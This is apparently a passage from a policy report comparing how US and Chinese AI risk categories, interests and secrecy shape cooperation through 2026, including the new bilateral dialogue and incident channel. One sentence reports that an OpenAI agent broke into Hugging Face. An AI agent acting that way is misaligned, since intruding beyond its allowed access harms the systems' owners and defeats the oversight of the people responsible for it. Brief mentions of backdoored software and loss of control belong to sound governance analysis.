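| Market concentration | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Named once |
| Unequal access to AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Part | In every summit text, marginal since September 2026 |

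## Whether disagreement about categories shapes cooperation

Between 2023 and 2026, governments included cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control in their joint texts, then left them out, then included them again. At least three things could explain what governments choose to work on together.

One view is that categories shape governments' priorities. Officials find it hard to set up an institute, pay for tests or hire staff for a risk until someone has named it. If this view is right, governments that share categories should cooperate more, and a new label should change the work done under it.

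Another possibility is that governments choose categories to fit their existing interests. A government that wants its companies to sell AI abroad will prefer a short list of risks, and one that can't buy advanced chips will list export controls as a danger. If so, a government's categories should change with its political aims, while the policies it cares about most should stay in place even when the terms used to describe them change.

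It is also possible that officials cooperate on the risks they can measure and discuss without giving away secrets, whatever they call those risks. Two rivals might then work together on fake images but refuse to discuss attacks on power grids, even if both think those attacks would be worse.

The United States and China are the best test of whether disagreement about categories shapes cooperation, because they lead in AI and distrust each other. Allies have so many other reasons to cooperate that it is hard to tell whether agreement about categories mattered.

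### What American and Chinese documents already shared

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. They read laws, standards and company papers in the original languages, tagged 430 passages, and rated the overlap on each risk as strong, moderate or weak. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public.

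The overlap was strong on unreliable systems and on systems whose workings users can't see. It was moderate on bias, poor robustness, models that nobody can interpret, weak cybersecurity, and dangerous capabilities, and weak only on privacy. The two governments therefore had plenty to work on by 2024, but shared categories don't appear to have been enough. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, little cooperation followed their agreement on nuclear weapons that year until they announced a new dialogue in May 2026.

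However, "moderate" covers some large differences. A Chinese state-linked think tank put hazardous chemicals under "content security" in its safety benchmark, alongside gambling and pornography, which leads to testing whether a chatbot produces forbidden text. American officials asked how much a model would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet, which leads to testing whether a person with the chatbot gets closer to a weapon. A model could pass one test and fail the other. This is good evidence that categories affect how officials test for a risk, but it is weak evidence about whether they will test together.

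The comparison is dated because many of its American passages come from the Biden order that President Trump has since revoked. Nine executive branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages. The researchers also did not measure how often two coders agreed.

Siddiqui and colleagues expected some American policies to outlast the change of president. Export controls on chips began under Trump, expanded four times under Biden and continued when Trump returned. Both administrations also tried to shape international technical standards and kept some talks with Beijing open. The most notable change by 2025, when the researchers wrote, was that the new administration avoided the word "safety". The continuity in policy fits the view that interests shape cooperation more than categories do.

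China's behaviour fits this pattern too, as each government treats its own restrictions as security measures and the other's as hostile. *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (News, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain" of export controls on 4 December 2026, although Beijing has proposed its own controls on AI tools capable of hacking.

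Interests can explain almost any decision after the fact. If the United States had signed the Paris Call in 2018, someone could have cited its interest in stopping cyberattacks. Explanations based on interests are informative only if they predict which interest a government will put first.

### What rivals can share safely

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) starts from technical work rather than lists of risks. It distinguishes coordination, in which countries state common goals and pursue them in parallel, from collaboration, in which they do something jointly. The Seoul ministers' statement was an example of coordination, and a joint test of a model by the British and American institutes was an example of collaboration.

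Rivals have shared safety technology before without giving away weapons secrets. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Bucknall and colleagues asked whether cooperation on AI safety could do any of four kinds of damage:

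- advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere
- help a rival catch up or get ahead
- expose secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in a country's power grid
- let a rival do harm directly, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software

They then applied these questions to four areas of research.

| Area | Judgement | Main reason | Exception or complication |
|---|---|---|---|
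| Verification: ways to check a claim, such as how much computing power a company used | Easier | It confirms what someone has already claimed, so it rarely improves a model | Inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security |
| Protocols: shared procedures and standards | Easier | They mostly write down what everyone already knows | A country can bend a standard to suit its own firms |
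| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Harder | General tools can also help to build stronger models, and a partner could tamper with them | Basic testing software, such as Britain's Inspect, probably carries little risk of exposing secrets |
| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Harder | Techniques that draw out a model's full ability can also improve it, and some tests reveal secrets | Tests for bias or false content reveal little |

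The entry on evaluations is the most relevant to the lists. A joint test of a model's ability to attack a country's networks may require someone to describe those networks, whereas a joint test for bias does not. This may be why the international network of AI institutes has tested help with fraud but not help with biological weapons, even though the Seoul ministers had named biological weapons but not fraud.

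The judgements are the researchers' own. They did not score the areas, test their framework on past agreements, or study the benefits of cooperation, so a project could be safe to share but achieve nothing. They also say that cooperation in the harder areas may still be worthwhile. The British and American institutes carry out joint evaluations, which suggests that trust between the partners matters as well as the subject.

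### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists from rival countries have also written a joint list of research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) updates a first edition from 2025. The organisers drafted it from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, sent the draft to everyone attending a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, and revised it over several rounds. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

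The research has four parts: assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling them after release, and making society more resilient. Resilience became a separate part in 2026 because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The priorities also fall into seven policy areas, with cyber misuse first. The others are biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, models that anyone can download, and loss of control.

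The writers argue that much of this research is an "area of mutual interest", which rivals can share without giving up much advantage. Their examples are some verification methods, risk management standards, thresholds for unacceptable risk, and risk evaluations. Boeing and Airbus similarly compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash harms the whole industry.

On evaluations, they cite Bucknall and colleagues, who had judged that area harder to cooperate on. The judgments differ partly because they concern different levels of evaluation work. Rivals can share advice on how to document a test, but not the questions that would show whether a model can design a pathogen. Several priorities in the Singapore text are hard to cooperate on, including tougher tests of offensive cyber abilities.

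Casper and colleagues name research priorities in the hope of influencing funding. Their text came out in the summer of 2026, so its effect on budgets is not yet clear. They are cautious about what research can do, since existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents if developers had had stronger reasons to use them.

The text is good evidence that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on what to study, but weaker evidence about governments. The contributors excluded policy research and looked for points of broad consensus, which left out the most contested questions. The text is also not independent of the other lists, because Yoshua Bengio sat on the steering committee and several of the writers also worked on his report.

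### Cyberattacks: a shared category with little cooperation

Cyberattacks appear on all eight expert and government lists in the crosswalk. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls AI-enabled cyber risks and biological misuse "logical starting points" for cooperation between the United States and China. Xiao, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests the two governments could agree which infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities.

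The United States and China have mostly accused each other of creating security risks. American officials have restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters on cybersecurity grounds and considered security reviews of Chinese models. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that America's lead was the best defence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

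Both governments name the risk, so a lack of shared categories cannot explain the lack of joint work on it. Secrecy could, because working together on attacks against infrastructure would expose the infrastructure's weaknesses. Self-interest could also explain it, because a government that warns about hacking may want to keep its own ability to hack. Both explanations predict the same result here, so this case is not evidence for one over the other.

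Xiao blames politics more than technology, and notes that experts from both countries already discuss many of these problems in unofficial meetings. Those discussions suggest that secrecy is not the whole explanation. But Xiao's remedies include avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, which would also suit Beijing.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle to cooperation on defence. Both countries use much of the same software, and fixing a flaw protects everyone who installs the update. Xiao notes that an open Chinese model from Z.ai reportedly helped contain the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face. Anyone could download the model, so using it required no negotiation.

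### Nuclear weapons: an agreement without a category

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two rivals' clearest agreement, but few of the lists cover the risk, since several leave out military uses of AI. The two countries made little progress on a subject that all the lists include.

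Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, said the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on that topic, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Such talks let experts speak candidly, and governments sometimes use them to try out ideas. If Shanahan is right, naming a problem precisely did matter, but a small group did this in private meetings and settled on one question rather than a taxonomy.

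The agreement also didn't require either government to reveal secrets, such as how its command system works, and neither can check what the other does. This supports the idea that rivals cooperate where they can talk safely, but contradicts the idea that they must first be able to measure the risk.

Shared interests also explain the agreement. Both countries would lose from an accidental nuclear war, and the promise required them to give up little if neither was planning to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Agreeing to limit something that one side wanted to do would be a harder test of cooperation.

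### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, and then none for two years. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new one. Bessent said it would help keep powerful models from "non-state actors". South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) names terrorists and criminal gangs as the shared worry.

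A category defined by the actor is convenient for both sides because it covers a gang that uses a model to hack a bank, but not an intelligence service that does the same. In this case, the two sides' interests probably shaped the category, rather than the reverse.

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi formally set up the AI dialogue and agreed to create a channel for warning each other of incidents. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House also said they had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence". The announcement from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), used "AI" throughout. Both governments accepted the agreement despite this difference in terms.

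Trump and Xi did not agree on how much to do. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Xi then called for AI to remain under human control, Arab News' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports. China also prefers the United Nations as the main forum for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), while Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

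On 10 November Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)), but nobody has announced a joint test. Best practices and incident warnings are protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues judged easier for rivals to share.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the leaders' written statements do not include this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's more general version, in which Xi told Trump that they should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

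Without a text of the agreement, it is hard to know what either side promised. An officer who approves an AI system's plan without reading it is "involved" in the decision, but would fail the Alan Turing Institute's test of meaningful control. The vague wording may have made the agreement possible, but it also makes the agreement easy to evade.

The rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. On 30 November American agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, and Beijing called this "smearing", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Neither government gave up anything it valued highly to get the dialogue. This fits the view that interests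 come first, but that view doesn't predict which subjects the talks would cover. Whether the governments could discuss a subject without giving away secrets is a better predictor.

### Whether the security label helps

Calling AI a security problem may affect what governments do about it. Critics object both to how much risk governments accept and to which risks they ignore.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, make the complaint about accepted risk in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They begin with nuclear power. In the middle of the Cold War, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 100 deaths a year per million people, and that designers should aim for 0.1. Starr thought engineers should estimate risks and a democratic society should decide which to accept.

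Nobody has set such limits for AI. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies and some AI safety organisations have filled the gap, using an arms race with China to justify putting unreliable systems into military use. Khlaaf and Myers West accept security as a goal, and argue that lower standards would weaken American defences because adversaries could exploit the systems' flaws.

The best evidence against the security approach is that companies write their own limits, while governments have yet to agree on the shared ones that the Seoul ministers wanted. A defender of the approach could reply that shared limits were already missing before governments changed the label, since the summits of 2023 and 2024 were about "safety". The defender could add that Starr was dealing with a technology whose accidents engineers could estimate, whereas nobody has a comparable method for loss of control.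 These are good replies to the claim that the security label caused the lack of shared limits. They don't answer the point that an arms race makes those limits harder to agree on, and Trump's June order did rule out mandatory licences.

Some critics complain that security lists crowd out concerns about fairness, jobs and the concentration of power. Britain's institute dropped bias as a focus when it changed its name, and the Trump administration had diversity and misinformation removed from NIST's general risk framework. Only two of the eight lists in the crosswalk clearly include concentration of power.

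Defenders of a list that omits a risk can answer that another body may handle it, as Britain's equality regulators handle bias. This argument is weaker in the United States, where the government changed the framework meant for everyone, not only the remit of a security body. It is also weak for concentration of power, which has no obvious regulator, especially when a government holds the power.

Research on AI ethics and AI safety may not have to compete. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares papers from the two fields and finds several risks covered in both, such as systems that do something other than what their designers specified. But this overlap does not guarantee each field a share of the budget, and a testing institute with a small staff has to choose what to work on.

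The argument for a narrow list is that governments will act on it. The American administration that removed "safety" from its testing centre's name still signed an accord on cyber, biological and chemical threats and agreed with China on an incident channel. But the broad New Delhi declaration committed its many signatories to very little.

Some evidence points the other way. The broad Paris statement of 2025 came with a new platform to support AI in the public interest, while only six countries have signed the narrow Paris Call of 2026. Governments also regularly act on broad lists at home. The EU can fine companies over recruitment software, and Chinese regulators test chatbots for discriminatory answers. So the claim is at most true of cooperation between governments, and perhaps only between rivals.

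Xiao disputes even that. Xiao uses the three headings of the International AI Safety Report as an agenda for US-China dialogue, and suggests that systemic risks, such as harm to children and lost jobs, may be the least politically sensitive, so the two governments could show goodwill there first. Labeling a risk as a security matter can also hinder cooperation, because it gives each country a reason to treat the other's models, robots and chips as the threat. Child safety does not have this drawback. But so far the two governments have announced measures on incidents, testing and military decisions, and none on children or jobs.

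### What shared terms can do without shared priorities

Rivals can agree on what words mean without agreeing on which risks matter most. For example, the first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers used "non-equivalent definitions and classification schemes". It therefore includes a glossary that states only how it uses each term and does not claim that its definitions are better than others, so contributors did not have to give up their preferred taxonomies.

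In December 2022 the European Union and the United States published a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI, which called for common terminology so that the two sides could compare their ways of managing risk. In 2023 they followed it with a list of 65 terms. Their priorities have since diverged sharply, with fines for developers in Europe and voluntary testing in the United States, so the shared definitions evidently did not bring the two policies together. They can still be useful, because an American company has to explain its tests to European officials even if the US government objects to the fines.

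A common definition would be of most practical use in the new incident channel between Washington and Beijing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the governments have not publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They also have not published a definition of a serious incident. Bucknall and colleagues had suggested that rivals could work on a common definition of an AI incident, which would reveal no secrets.

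The existing American and Chinese definitions would cause confusion. The American "control incident" covers only AI agents that act without instructions, whereas China's Framework 2.0 also uses "loss of control" for terrorists who learn how to make weapons. Beijing could send a warning about loss of control that referred to a terrorist, and officials in Washington could look for a runaway agent instead. Xiao warns that governments may have little time to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack, so this kind of mistake could be dangerous. The two countries could prevent it with a short list of definitions, even if they never agree on which incident would be worse.
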